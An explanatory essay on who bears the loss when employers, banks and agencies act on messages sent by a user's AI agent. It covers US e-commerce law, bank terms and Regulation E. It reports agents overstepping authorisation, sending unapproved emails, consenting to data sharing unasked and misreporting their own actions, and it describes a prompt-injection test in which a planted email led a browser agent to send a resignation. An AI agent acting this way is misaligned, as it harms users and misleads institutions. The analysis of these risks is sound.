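# When Employers, Banks and Agencies Act on Messages Sent by a User's AI Agent

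## How an agent's message comes to look like its user's

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending an email, paying a bill or filling in a form. Many agents act from the user's own accounts. The employer, bank, business or public agency at the other end (the institution) then usually sees the user's name and address but no sign that the message came from an agent.

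Most messages that agents send from users' accounts matter little, but a few change someone's legal or financial position, such as a resignation, a money transfer, a signed contract or the withdrawal of a claim. Suppose an institution acts on one of these, and the next day the account holder (the person whose mailbox or login the agent used) objects that she never approved it. They must then settle whether the message binds her, and if the money has gone or the employer has hired a replacement, someone has to bear the loss. Legislatures and courts developed most of the rules for such disputes with human agents, forged signatures and stolen passwords in mind, and software that the user herself let into the account is not quite like any of these.

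### How the agent gets in

Before an agent can send anything, it needs delegated access, which is permission for software to use an account. For email, this access usually comes through a token. The user signs in on the mail provider's own page, which lists the permissions the agent's maker is requesting, and agrees to them. The provider then issues the token, a long string of characters that the agent's software sends with each later request in place of a password. The user can cancel the token without changing the password. But permission to send mail generally covers any message to anyone, so the same permission lets an agent send a lunch invitation or a resignation.

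Products also add their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* that Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, but that Claude by default asks the user before sending each message. Google enforces the permission and Anthropic's software enforces the request for approval, but the recipient can't see either.

In a workplace, the account holder may not have approved the agent's access. One of Anthropic's setup guides for administrators includes an optional field for "a user email to impersonate", used when the agent needs access to Gmail and other Google office data. This works through domain-wide delegation, which lets an administrator centrally give a program access to employees' mailboxes. The permission then comes from the employer, which may also later receive the agent's message.

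Other users give the agent their username and password. The agent can then open whatever the user can open, and the service receives the same credentials the user would enter. In a passage on giving passwords to third parties, Captain Compliance, a data-privacy company, quotes the investor Michael Mignano, who expects the new personal assistants to "change modern security norms for consumers".

An agent can also work inside the user's browser, where the user is already logged in to their bank, mailbox and benefits portal. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in Atlas, the company's browser, as viewing pages and producing clicks and keystrokes "just as you would". Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also has a "logged out mode", in which the agent acts without account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user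 in control on sensitive sites. A logged-out agent avoids being mistaken for the user, but it can't do most of the errands for which people want an agent in their accounts.

A mailbox deserves particular care because many services reset forgotten passwords by email, so whoever controls it may be able to take over the user's other accounts. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, makes this point and relays reports of people whose agents read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own. It also describes a more cautious arrangement with a much less capable agent, which can read mail but has no internet connection and leaves its drafts in a text file for a person to review.

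### One night, four institutions

In an invented example, Ana has connected an agent to her mailbox, given it her bank login and let it work in her browser. In one night, the agent sends her employer her resignation, makes an instant transfer of $4,800 to the wrong payee, e-signs a 12-month equipment lease at $300 a month, and withdraws her appeal against a decision on her benefits. The employer, the bank, the leasing company and the benefits agency each receive something that looks like it came from Ana herself. None of them can see what she had told the agent, so the example leaves that open.

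Ana's agent sends the resignation to the employer by email. It gives her mail provider the text and a valid token, and the provider's server delivers the message to the employer's server, which can run three standard checks.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) concerns the sending server. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The employer's server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and compares it with the server that has just connected. Ana's provider is on the list, so the message passes.
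2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) concerns the contents. The provider's server computes a cryptographic signature over the body and selected header lines, using a private key that belongs to the domain. The employer's server fetches the matching public key and verifies the signature. A pass shows that a holder of the domain's key signed the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
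3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these results to the address that the reader sees. A message can pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that appears nowhere on the screen. DMARC therefore requires that the domain in the visible "From" line match one that passed, and it lets the domain's owner publish what recipients should do with failures. Ana's visible address matches.

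Engineers designed these checks to catch forgers who put somebody else's domain on mail from their own servers, and the checks work for that purpose. All three concern the domain. The employer relies on the provider's control of logins and tokens to ensure that the message came from Ana's mailbox and not from her neighbour's at the same provider, and the agent's token was valid. None of the checks takes into account who wrote the text, so if Ana had typed the resignation herself, the employer's server would have recorded the same three passes. The technical headers may show that the message entered through a programming interface, but ordinary mail-merge and sales software can leave the same trace.

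The bank's position is similar. It compares the password with its records and perhaps asks for a one-time code. A successful login shows that whoever logged in had the right credentials, and Ana's agent had them because she supplied them. If the code comes by email, the agent can read it. If Ana logged in herself and left the browser open, the bank checked her credentials before the agent started using the account. Agents have already accessed customers' bank accounts, and checking the password doesn't help a bank detect them.

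Signing services commonly email a link to the signer, so the leasing company's record shows that someone with access to Ana's mailbox opened the link and completed the steps. The benefits agency sees a withdrawal from her portal account.

### Four histories behind one email

Ana's resignation could have come about in several ways. She may have told the agent to send it that night, then changed her mind the next morning after the agent had done as she asked. She may have written "tell them I'm leaving at the end of the month", meaning a committee, and the agent misunderstood. She may have asked for a draft to consider overnight, and the agent sent it without her permission. Or the agent may have been subject to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. A stranger could have done this by emailing Ana. In every case, the employer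 receives the same email with the same three passes.

In a test, OpenAI used prompt injection to make its browser agent send a message the user had not requested. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the company trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent, and the attacker planted a malicious email in a test user's inbox. Later, while scanning the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation to the user's chief executive. The Decoder, describing the same exploit, adds that such an attack could also forward sensitive mail, transfer money or delete files, since the agent can do much of what the user can. OpenAI trained an update to Atlas against such attacks, but does not expect prompt injection to go away.

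An agent can exceed its user's instructions even when no one has attacked it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing so. Each task defined in advance what the user asked for, what counted as finishing, and which actions were forbidden because they fell outside the request. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but every task could be completed without them. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations.

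Every task also put some pressure on the agent. The pressure was either ordinary, such as a vague request, a phrase with two readings, an expired instruction still in memory, or a shortcut that took fewer steps than the permitted route, or malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, each with one ordinary and one malicious version, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. These rates apply only when the pressure is present. Vague requests are presumably much more common in daily life than planted commands, so ordinary pressure may account for an even larger share of overstepping in practice.

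Zhang and colleagues read too much into their headline figure when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. The tasks were built around known failures and run for about five minutes each on simulated services. Another finding applies better to Ana's case. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so completing the task did not show that the agent had stayed within its authorisation.

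It is also not always clear whether an agent has done more than it was asked. In one of the tasks, a user asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. It sent the dates along with the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but the AI model that judged the runs did not. They disagreed even though both had the full record, and an employer has only the email.

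Users also report that agents act against or beyond their instructions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work, and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. In 13.0% of these instances, users complained that the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 7.5% that it acted outside the scope of the task, and in 4.2% that it took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. The posts come largely from programmers, and people post about what annoys them, so these percentages describe complaints and don't measure how often agents fail.

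### What has happened so far

The best-attributed incident of unapproved email in 2026 involved Instinct, a personal assistant then open only to invited users. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), an entry in a public register of reported AI failures, is dated 21 August 2026. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told it that it had broken her trust, and disconnected her email. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after the incident, describes an "autonomous personal assistant that acts on your behalf" and that may engage third parties in doing so.

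An AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, classes the Instinct episode as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody has documented any actual harm. It also states that the assistant kept accessing inboxes after users revoked access. The AI Incident Database lists a narrower claim, that after a user disconnected Google, Instinct summarised emails it had retained. The difference matters to anyone relying on the disconnect button, because cancelling a token stops new reading and sending but does not erase copies already made.

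Also in August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send, answer and forward mail from a connected Gmail account. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* notes no actual incidents. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read mail are set to "Always allow" by default, and tools that write or delete are set to "Needs approval". The user can change these defaults. 9to5Google observed that with approval off, a reply can go out "sight-unseen". In what Anthropic calls Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On business plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members may turn off approval. It would be misleading to call every message sent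 this way unauthorised, because the user has agreed in advance to let messages go out unseen, though not to what each one says.

A more alarming story spread in September on much weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported on 20 September that a Reddit user claimed ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Katie Miller posted screenshots of the Reddit discussion to X the same day, and her post drew more than 8.2 million views. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that the message had been sent.

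The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT's own account of its actions, and such accounts are weak evidence. In the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues classified, cases where agents misreported their own actions made up 10.3% of all instances. Typically, the agents reported work they had never done. A copy in the sent folder or confirmation from the FBI would be much stronger evidence.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to iMessage. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Later that February, Summer Yue said her own OpenClaw agent had lost an instruction to ask her before acting, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

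In these cases, agents sent messages that their users had not approved, or at least their users said so. As of early December 2026, however, no published case appears to document an employer, bank or public agency taking a hard-to-reverse step because of such a message. The resignation mentioned in the coverage was part of an OpenAI test, and no real chief executive received it. The closest case is a reported incident, described in one sentence by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries, in which an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurer and the insurer reopened an investigation. But an insurer can close an investigation again, and the society does not indicate that the user was worse off.

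It is hard to judge how reassuring this is. An institution that cannot tell an agent's message from a person's will not report having acted on one, and an account holder who settles quietly with an employer leaves no public record. In a survey of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that the failures users rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Users have also had the option to let Claude send Gmail messages without approval for only a few months. Ana's night remains hypothetical, but each of her four institutions already accepts messages through channels that an agent can use.

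### The terms of the dispute

Three legal terms recur in arguments about cases like Ana's. Attribution means treating an electronic act as a particular person's. Actual authority is an agent's power to act for someone, based on what that person told the agent it may do. Apparent authority is the power to bind someone, based on what that person led an outsider reasonably to believe. The employer's email checks and the bank's password check can at most support attribution, because neither shows what Ana told her agent.

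People who would hold the account holder to the agent's message argue that Ana chose the agent, gave it access to her accounts and was better placed than any stranger to limit what it could do. Those who would make the institution bear the loss answer that the bank or employer designs the process, can build in a delay or a phone call, and can spread a loss that might ruin one person. Others propose that agents identify themselves and carry a cryptographically signed record of what the user allowed, which the recipient can check before acting. Advocates of confirmation would require the user to approve each consequential action before the message takes effect.

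## The view that account holders should answer for what their agents send

Supporters of this view would let Ana's employer accept her resignation, and let the leasing company hold her to the lease, whatever she had told the agent. They argue that even if Ana did not want to resign, she was better able than her employer to prevent the trouble, because only she could choose the agent, decide which accounts it could enter, and require it to ask before each message.

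The employer also cannot see what instructions led to the email. If a resignation counted only when the sender's private instructions supported it, the employer would have to investigate every resignation, including those that people typed themselves. Such a rule would also give an excuse to anyone who changed their mind. Someone who signed a lease and then found a cheaper one could blame the software, and most of the evidence would be in her own chat history.

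US courts generally judge agreement by what a reasonable person would take from someone's words and conduct, rather than by what that person privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm that the seller, Zehmer, had written out on the back of a restaurant bill. He insisted that he had been joking, but the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. Zehmer wrote and signed the paper himself, whereas in a dispute over an agent's message, the employer first has to show that the words were Ana's.

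Agents would also be less useful if their messages bound nobody. A supplier that ships goods on an agent's order needs to know that the customer can't cancel because the software misread her. Otherwise the supplier will phone to check, or refuse such orders, and the user will lose much of the time she hoped to save. Businesses already answer for some of their own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for bad advice from the chatbot on its website, and a customer who relies on that ruling may find it awkward to deny responsibility for her own agent. The case is a limited precedent, however. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, points out that it concerned negligence, not whether a contract had been formed.

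The argument from control has limits too. Ana can restrict the agent's access, but, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues showed, she can't be sure it will follow her instructions within those restrictions. A supporter can reply that Ana, unlike her employer, accepted this risk when she connected the agent. That reply works for someone who installed an assistant and switched off approvals, but not for an employee whose company gave a program access to her mailbox through domain-wide delegation. The company made that choice, so the same reasoning would make it responsible.

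An account holder can be made to answer for an agent's message without being bound by it. A court could treat the resignation as Ana's and end her job, or it could let her keep the job but make her pay what the employer had spent on finding a replacement. Both remedies protect an employer that acted reasonably, but the second leaves Ana much better off. The statutes mostly concern the first remedy.

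### What the US statutes settle

Two statutes contain most of the US law written specifically for contracts made by software. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Both were mainly meant to stop courts from rejecting a contract or signature merely because it was electronic.

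Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". With approvals off, Ana's agent fits this definition. If she had read the resignation and clicked "send", an individual would have reviewed it, and the agent would have been more like a word processor. E-SIGN's definition specifies that there must be no review "at the time of the action or response". Under that wording, finding the email in the sent folder the next morning is too late to count as review.

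Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the other side may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Ana's employer could therefore produce its email checks and evidence about who had access to her mailbox, which might show convincingly that the message left her account. But section 9 contains no test for whether something her software did in that account counts as her act.

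The Commission's official comments go further than the text. They describe an electronic agent as a tool, and they count what a person's tool does among that person's own actions. They also give three examples of a purchase order that belongs to the person it names:

- she types her name on it;
- her employee types her name with her authority;
- her computer issues the order when stock levels meet conditions that she programmed.

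Supporters can rely on the third example because the owner of the computer never sees the order. But she did set the conditions for it, just as she gave the employee authority. If Ana asked for a draft to consider overnight and the agent sent it, she neither set conditions for sending it nor gave the agent authority to send it. Courts often follow the comments, but no legislature enacted them as law.

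Under a second part of section 9, the effect of a record that a court has attributed to someone depends on the surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. Banks have such agreements with their customers and have begun to use them.

Under Section 14, the parties' electronic agents may form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. An electronic agent may also form a contract with a person. Without this section, Ana might argue that no lease existed because she never intended to lease anything. According to the comments, that argument fails because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

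Section 14 establishes that interacting programs can form a contract, which removes one objection to the lease, but the leasing company must still show under section 9 that the signature was Ana's act. Section 14 refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", so it presupposes a link between each program and a party. If a thief set up a program to order equipment in Ana's name, that program would still interact with the supplier's, but nobody would think that section 14 alone made Ana the customer.

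Section 14 is also little help with the other events of Ana's night, because neither resigning nor withdrawing a benefits appeal forms a contract; a resignation ends one. UETA excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its article on funds transfers, so the $4,800 payment falls under separate rules. Section 9 applies more broadly because UETA defines a transaction to include business, commercial and governmental affairs. It could cover the resignation and, if a state agency handles the benefits, the withdrawn appeal.

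E-SIGN states a condition that is only implied in section 14 of UETA. Under 15 USC 7001(h), nobody may deny legal effect to a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped create or deliver it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase. According to TinyFish, the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated attribution as a question for existing common law. E-SIGN also lets a state that adopts the official text of UETA apply it in place of this part of the federal Act, so in most states attribution depends on section 9 of UETA.

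The gap caused little trouble while programs did only what their owners had specified. TinyFish contrasts this with an experiment published in 2026, in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. Along the way, the agent consented without asking to share the user's data for personalised advertising, apparently treating this as a required step. Nobody had authorised the data sharing, although the same program agreed to it in the same visit as the subscription the user had authorised.

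Legislatures can write a stronger rule, and Connecticut has done so for leases of goods. Under its version of Article 2A, the part of the Uniform Commercial Code on leases, a person who uses an electronic agent is bound by what the agent does. If Connecticut law governed Ana's equipment lease, the leasing company would not need to prove separately that the agent's act was hers. It could show that she used the agent and claim the $3,600 due over the year.

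The Uniform Law Commission wrote a similar rule in the same year as UETA, in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. That Act covers software licences and similar deals, and only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. It binds a person to the operations of an electronic agent "that it has selected for making" an authentication, performance or agreement, but a court may grant relief when two electronic agents form a contract through fraud or electronic mistake. The Commission therefore knew how to bind users outright and chose weaker words for UETA, which is a good reason not to read UETA's section 14 as binding users outright.

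### Whether a malfunction or a hijacking should excuse the user

TinyFish describes a more detailed proposal made to UETA's drafters in a 1999 memorandum from a preliminary working group. It would have treated an electronic agent's operations as the acts of its user, but allowed the user defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The Act as passed contains neither this rule nor this set of defences, though section 10 has a narrower rule on errors.

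The proposed defences suit most versions of Ana's case. If she told the agent to send her resignation and regretted it by morning, she has no defence. If she asked only for a draft, she can plead lack of authority, and if a stranger planted instructions in an email, she can plead hijacking. The case is harder if the agent misunderstood a remark about leaving a committee. Ana might call this a malfunction or an unpredictable operation, but misreading a vague request is an ordinary risk of using a language model. A defence that covered every such mistake would leave the deeming rule with little effect.

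The defences also bring back the employer's original difficulty, which is that it can't tell which version of events is true. One answer is to make the user prove the defence. She can obtain the chat history and the agent's log of its actions more easily than the employer can, and she would lose if she had deleted them. This form of the view still binds account holders in most cases, and it seems fairer than one that ignores hijacking. But it depends on agent companies keeping records that users can obtain and courts can trust.

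The official comments to UETA show that the drafters expected the problem to grow. They assumed that a program could act only within its "preset programming", but recognized that software might become able to act autonomously and even rewrite its own instructions. They left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

Few courts have had the chance to do so. The closest case TinyFish identifies is a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, *Quoine v B2C2*, about cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trading firm that had profited sued. The exchange argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake about the price. That defence required the firm to have known about the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer who wrote the firm's software knew, because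 a deterministic program, which always responds to the same input in the same way, can do only what its programmer built into it. The majority upheld the trades, and one judge dissented.

The court said its reasoning was for deterministic programs, and it does not fit Ana's agent well. The engineers who trained the underlying model knew nothing about her job. Ana knew about the job but wrote no program, and she may have given only a vague instruction. Still, the outcome shows that a court may hold people to automated deals on absurd terms rather than undo them afterwards.

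Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by having software act for them. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge what the program does by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people behind it responsible. TinyFish takes their argument to mean that someone who deploys an AI agent can't escape a contract by saying they didn't know what the agent did.

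This is a strong answer to a user who says only "I never saw it", but a weaker reason to bind the account holder in every case. The people behind an AI program include its designers and deployers as well as its users, so the argument can apply to the agent's maker as easily as to Ana. A standard of reasonable care would also favour a user who left approvals on and lost control through an attack she could not have noticed. And Ayres and Balkin are largely concerned with harms such as defamation and copyright infringement, where somebody has to answer for damage. Whether a resignation email was Ana's act is a different question, which a finding that she was careless doesn't fully answer.

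Some scholars would move such disputes out of contract law. TinyFish describes a competing view that applying tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, may suit agents' unpredictable bargaining better than enforcing the terms they reach. Ana would then keep her job but might have to compensate her employer if she had been careless when setting up the agent. The leasing company could recover its costs but not the full $3,600. A business that depends on firm orders would like this less because it would have to prove both carelessness and loss.

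The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, is the most developed international text on attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It then limits when the other side can rely on the action. The law has no force until a country enacts it, and it covers forming and performing contracts, so it would be more relevant to Ana's lease than to her benefits appeal.

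The model law has a separate rule for unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that the user did not expect it.

If Ana's agent signs for one ordinary machine, she may satisfy the first condition, but the leasing company can rely on the signature because it has no reason to suspect anything. If the agent signs for 400 machines to be delivered to her flat, the company should probably have checked with her. The rule protects users from deals that look wrong to the other party. It protects them much less from plausible messages, and most of the messages Ana's agent sent that night were plausible.

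Ana might still dispute that she used the agent "for that purpose". She connected it to deal with her email, and signing a lease is arguably a different purpose. A court that defined the purpose broadly, as handling her affairs, would bind her to nearly everything the agent did. If the court defined the purpose by each instruction she gave, it would again have to ask what she had told the agent, which the leasing company can't see.

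### Banks write the view into their terms

In October and November 2026, before courts had settled the question, at least six large US banks told customers that the customers themselves would be responsible for what outside AI agents did with their accounts.

Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to restrict or block such tools. The new terms took effect on 24 November. Customers did not have to sign anything, because the terms apply to anyone who continues to use the service.

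The agreement itself is reportedly firmer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes section 15 as saying that the bank will treat an agent's instructions and transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", and need not check them first. Under the notice, the bank "may" treat a request as the customer's, whereas the quoted clause settles in advance that it will. The clause also goes beyond attributing the request to Ana, because it treats her as having given actual authority, which she may never have done. A customer who read only the notice could easily miss this.

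According to Faisal, the section makes customers solely responsible for keeping an agent within its authority. Under it, the bank does not monitor or review what agents do, including when someone has manipulated their inputs, for example through prompt injection. The definition of an AI agent includes software that acts non-autonomously, which might cover a scheduled bookkeeping script. These terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", and whether payment law permits them for consumers is a separate question.

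The term on revocation may matter most in practice. It requires customers to revoke an agent's authorisation properly and in good time, keep evidence that they did so, and produce it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. Suppose Ana disconnects the agent on Monday through its settings page, and on Tuesday it makes a transfer with the bank login it had stored. She believed its access had ended, but under the reported term she is still responsible for the transfer unless she had told the bank. A careful customer would change her password, notify the bank in writing and save a dated copy, but people who stop using an app after a free trial seldom do all of this.

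Much of this extends an older rule for human helpers. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats every transaction by a delegate or other representative as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. This applies until the customer withdraws the person's authority and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act.

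But the bank also gives its customers ways to control a human delegate. Each delegate enrols separately with their own username and password, so the bank can tell the delegate's transfers from the customer's. The customer can also limit some users to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with Ana's password has all of her powers, and its transfers look like hers. Applying the delegate rule to such an agent makes the customer responsible without the controls that made that responsibility tolerable. Wells Fargo can reportedly require customers to register their agents, which could narrow this difference if the bank does so.

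Other banks have adopted similar terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report from 18 November that Citi now holds customers responsible for activity through third-party AI tools, including what hackers do after a tool leaks the customer's credentials. PNC changed its terms on the day of the report, Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October. The banks reportedly won't reverse transactions that an automated assistant started, even if they were mistakes.

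According to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, the website terms of Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for its actions and errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". Under this wording, Ana could be responsible for a payment even if she proved that she had asked her agent only to draft it.

Citi exempts its own AI agents from the added liability. This is somewhat reasonable, since Citi, not the customer, controls those agents. The exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's software to a competitor's, and Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several large US banks are building their own AI assistants. Wells Fargo's notice, by contrast, makes customers responsible for the actions of people they let into their accounts, including actions taken through the bank's own AI tools.

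For payments, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from a US law firm, calls it "largely settled" that users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows, whether they gave them to a person or an AI. The exceptions are cases where the bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedures.

Even if that is right for banks, it is harder to apply to the other institutions. Ana and her bank had a contract before the transfer. Her employer might put a similar term in an employment contract or staff handbook, but few employees have agreed to one. The leasing company can't rely on a clause in the lease saying that an agent's signature binds her, because that clause has no force unless the lease already binds her. The benefits agency works under legislation and can't just add a term of its own.

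The bank terms may also delay a court ruling. Wells Fargo's May agreement requires binding arbitration for most disputes and has customers give up class actions. If the November version does the same, a customer who challenges section 15 will usually argue before a private arbitrator, whose decision binds nobody else and may never become public.

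## The view that institutions should bear the loss

The banks' new terms treat the customer as the one who can control the agent. People who think the institution should bear the loss focus on what happens after the agent's message arrives. Once Ana's agent orders the $4,800 transfer, the bank decides how the payment proceeds. It can cap first payments to a new payee, hold an unusual payment for an hour, or telephone her, but Ana has these safeguards only if the bank offers them.

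The bank also has information that Ana lacks. If forty customers who use the same assistant all pay the same stranger in one night, the bank can see all forty payments, while each customer sees only their own. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the programming interfaces behind online shopping already catch some mistakes by agents, because an attempt to spend more than the user's credit limit fails. A payment to the wrong person passes that check if Ana can afford it, so the bank would have to look for other signs of a mistake.

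A large bank can also spread losses. Suppose one customer in 10,000 loses $4,800 this way each year. If the bank spreads that loss across all 10,000, each pays 48 cents, but a customer who bore it alone might be unable to pay her rent. And a bank that has to refund such losses has a reason to prevent them.

Some historical evidence supports this view. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) compares how American and British banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could show that she was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff who grew careless because they knew that complaints would not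 be taken seriously. The two countries differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that who bears the loss may affect how well banks protect their customers.

The argument works less well for some of the other institutions. If Ana's employer is a dental practice with five staff, it can't spread the cost of hiring a replacement, and it receives too few resignations to notice a pattern. But it can easily ask her about the email. Spreading losses also means that customers who never give software access to their accounts pay for the losses of those who do. US law accepted a similar trade-off for electronic payments in 1978.

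### How Regulation E treats another person's transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who pay electronically, and Regulation E contains its detailed rules. They cover accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and its official comments. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

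- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so;
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

A large exclusion applies if the consumer gave the person making the transfer the "access device", which is a card, code or other means of getting into the account, such as a banking password. The transfer then does not count as unauthorised unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under an official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" even if a family member or co-worker goes beyond what she allowed. If Ana lent her brother her card and PIN to buy groceries and he withdrew $4,800, the loss would be hers. Under another comment, the consumer is protected if someone obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery.

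Consumers bear little of the loss from an unauthorised transfer. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer bears at most $50 if she notifies the bank within two business days of learning that the access device was lost or stolen, and generally at most $500 if she takes longer. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Compliance Cohort's *Consumer Negligence for Reg E Disputes* discusses a customer who wrote her PIN on the back of her debit card, and quotes the official comment that rules out greater liability for negligence.

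The procedure also favours the customer. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. It must also investigate quickly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the usual deadlines as ten business days for a preliminary answer and 45 days for a final one. A bank that needs the longer period generally has to credit the disputed money to the customer in the meantime.

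Section 1693l of title 15 of the US Code bars any agreement that waives a customer's rights under the Act, although a bank may promise more protection than the Act requires. Wells Fargo's reported clause treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, but it can't remove the $50 limit from a transfer that the Act treats as unauthorised. If the customer gave her password to someone who then overstepped, the bank could hold her liable without the clause. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes the banks' terms as making customers fully liable for AI assistants' incorrect transfers. That description is too broad for consumer accounts, but a customer who believes it may never file a claim that she would have won.

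The official comments on Regulation E remain in force. The CFPB withdrew 69 guidance documents in 2025, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains that this left the statutes, the regulations and the official interpretations of Regulation E unchanged.

### Whether Ana gave her password to a "person"

The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is "unclear, at best" whether the exclusion applies to AI agents.

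This may not help Ana, even though she gave her password to software rather than to a person. The first condition for an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is only a tool and nobody else was involved, Ana initiated the transfer herself and the bank owes her nothing. An open-source agent running on her own computer comes closest to this description.

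Many agents, however, run on a company's servers, and the company may store the user's password. A company is an organisation, so it can be the other person who initiated the transfer. But it is then also the person to whom Ana furnished the password, so the exclusion applies. To win, she would have to persuade a court that the company made the transfer but did not receive her password. That might work if two separate companies were involved, but it would be a strange finding if one company did both.

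Ana probably bears the loss from an ordinary mistake on either account of what the agent is. Goodwin reaches the same result more directly, reading the law to presume that a transfer is authorised once the consumer has provided credentials so that an agent can pay, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. This reading is reasonable if the agent misunderstood her, but less convincing if a stranger took control of the agent.

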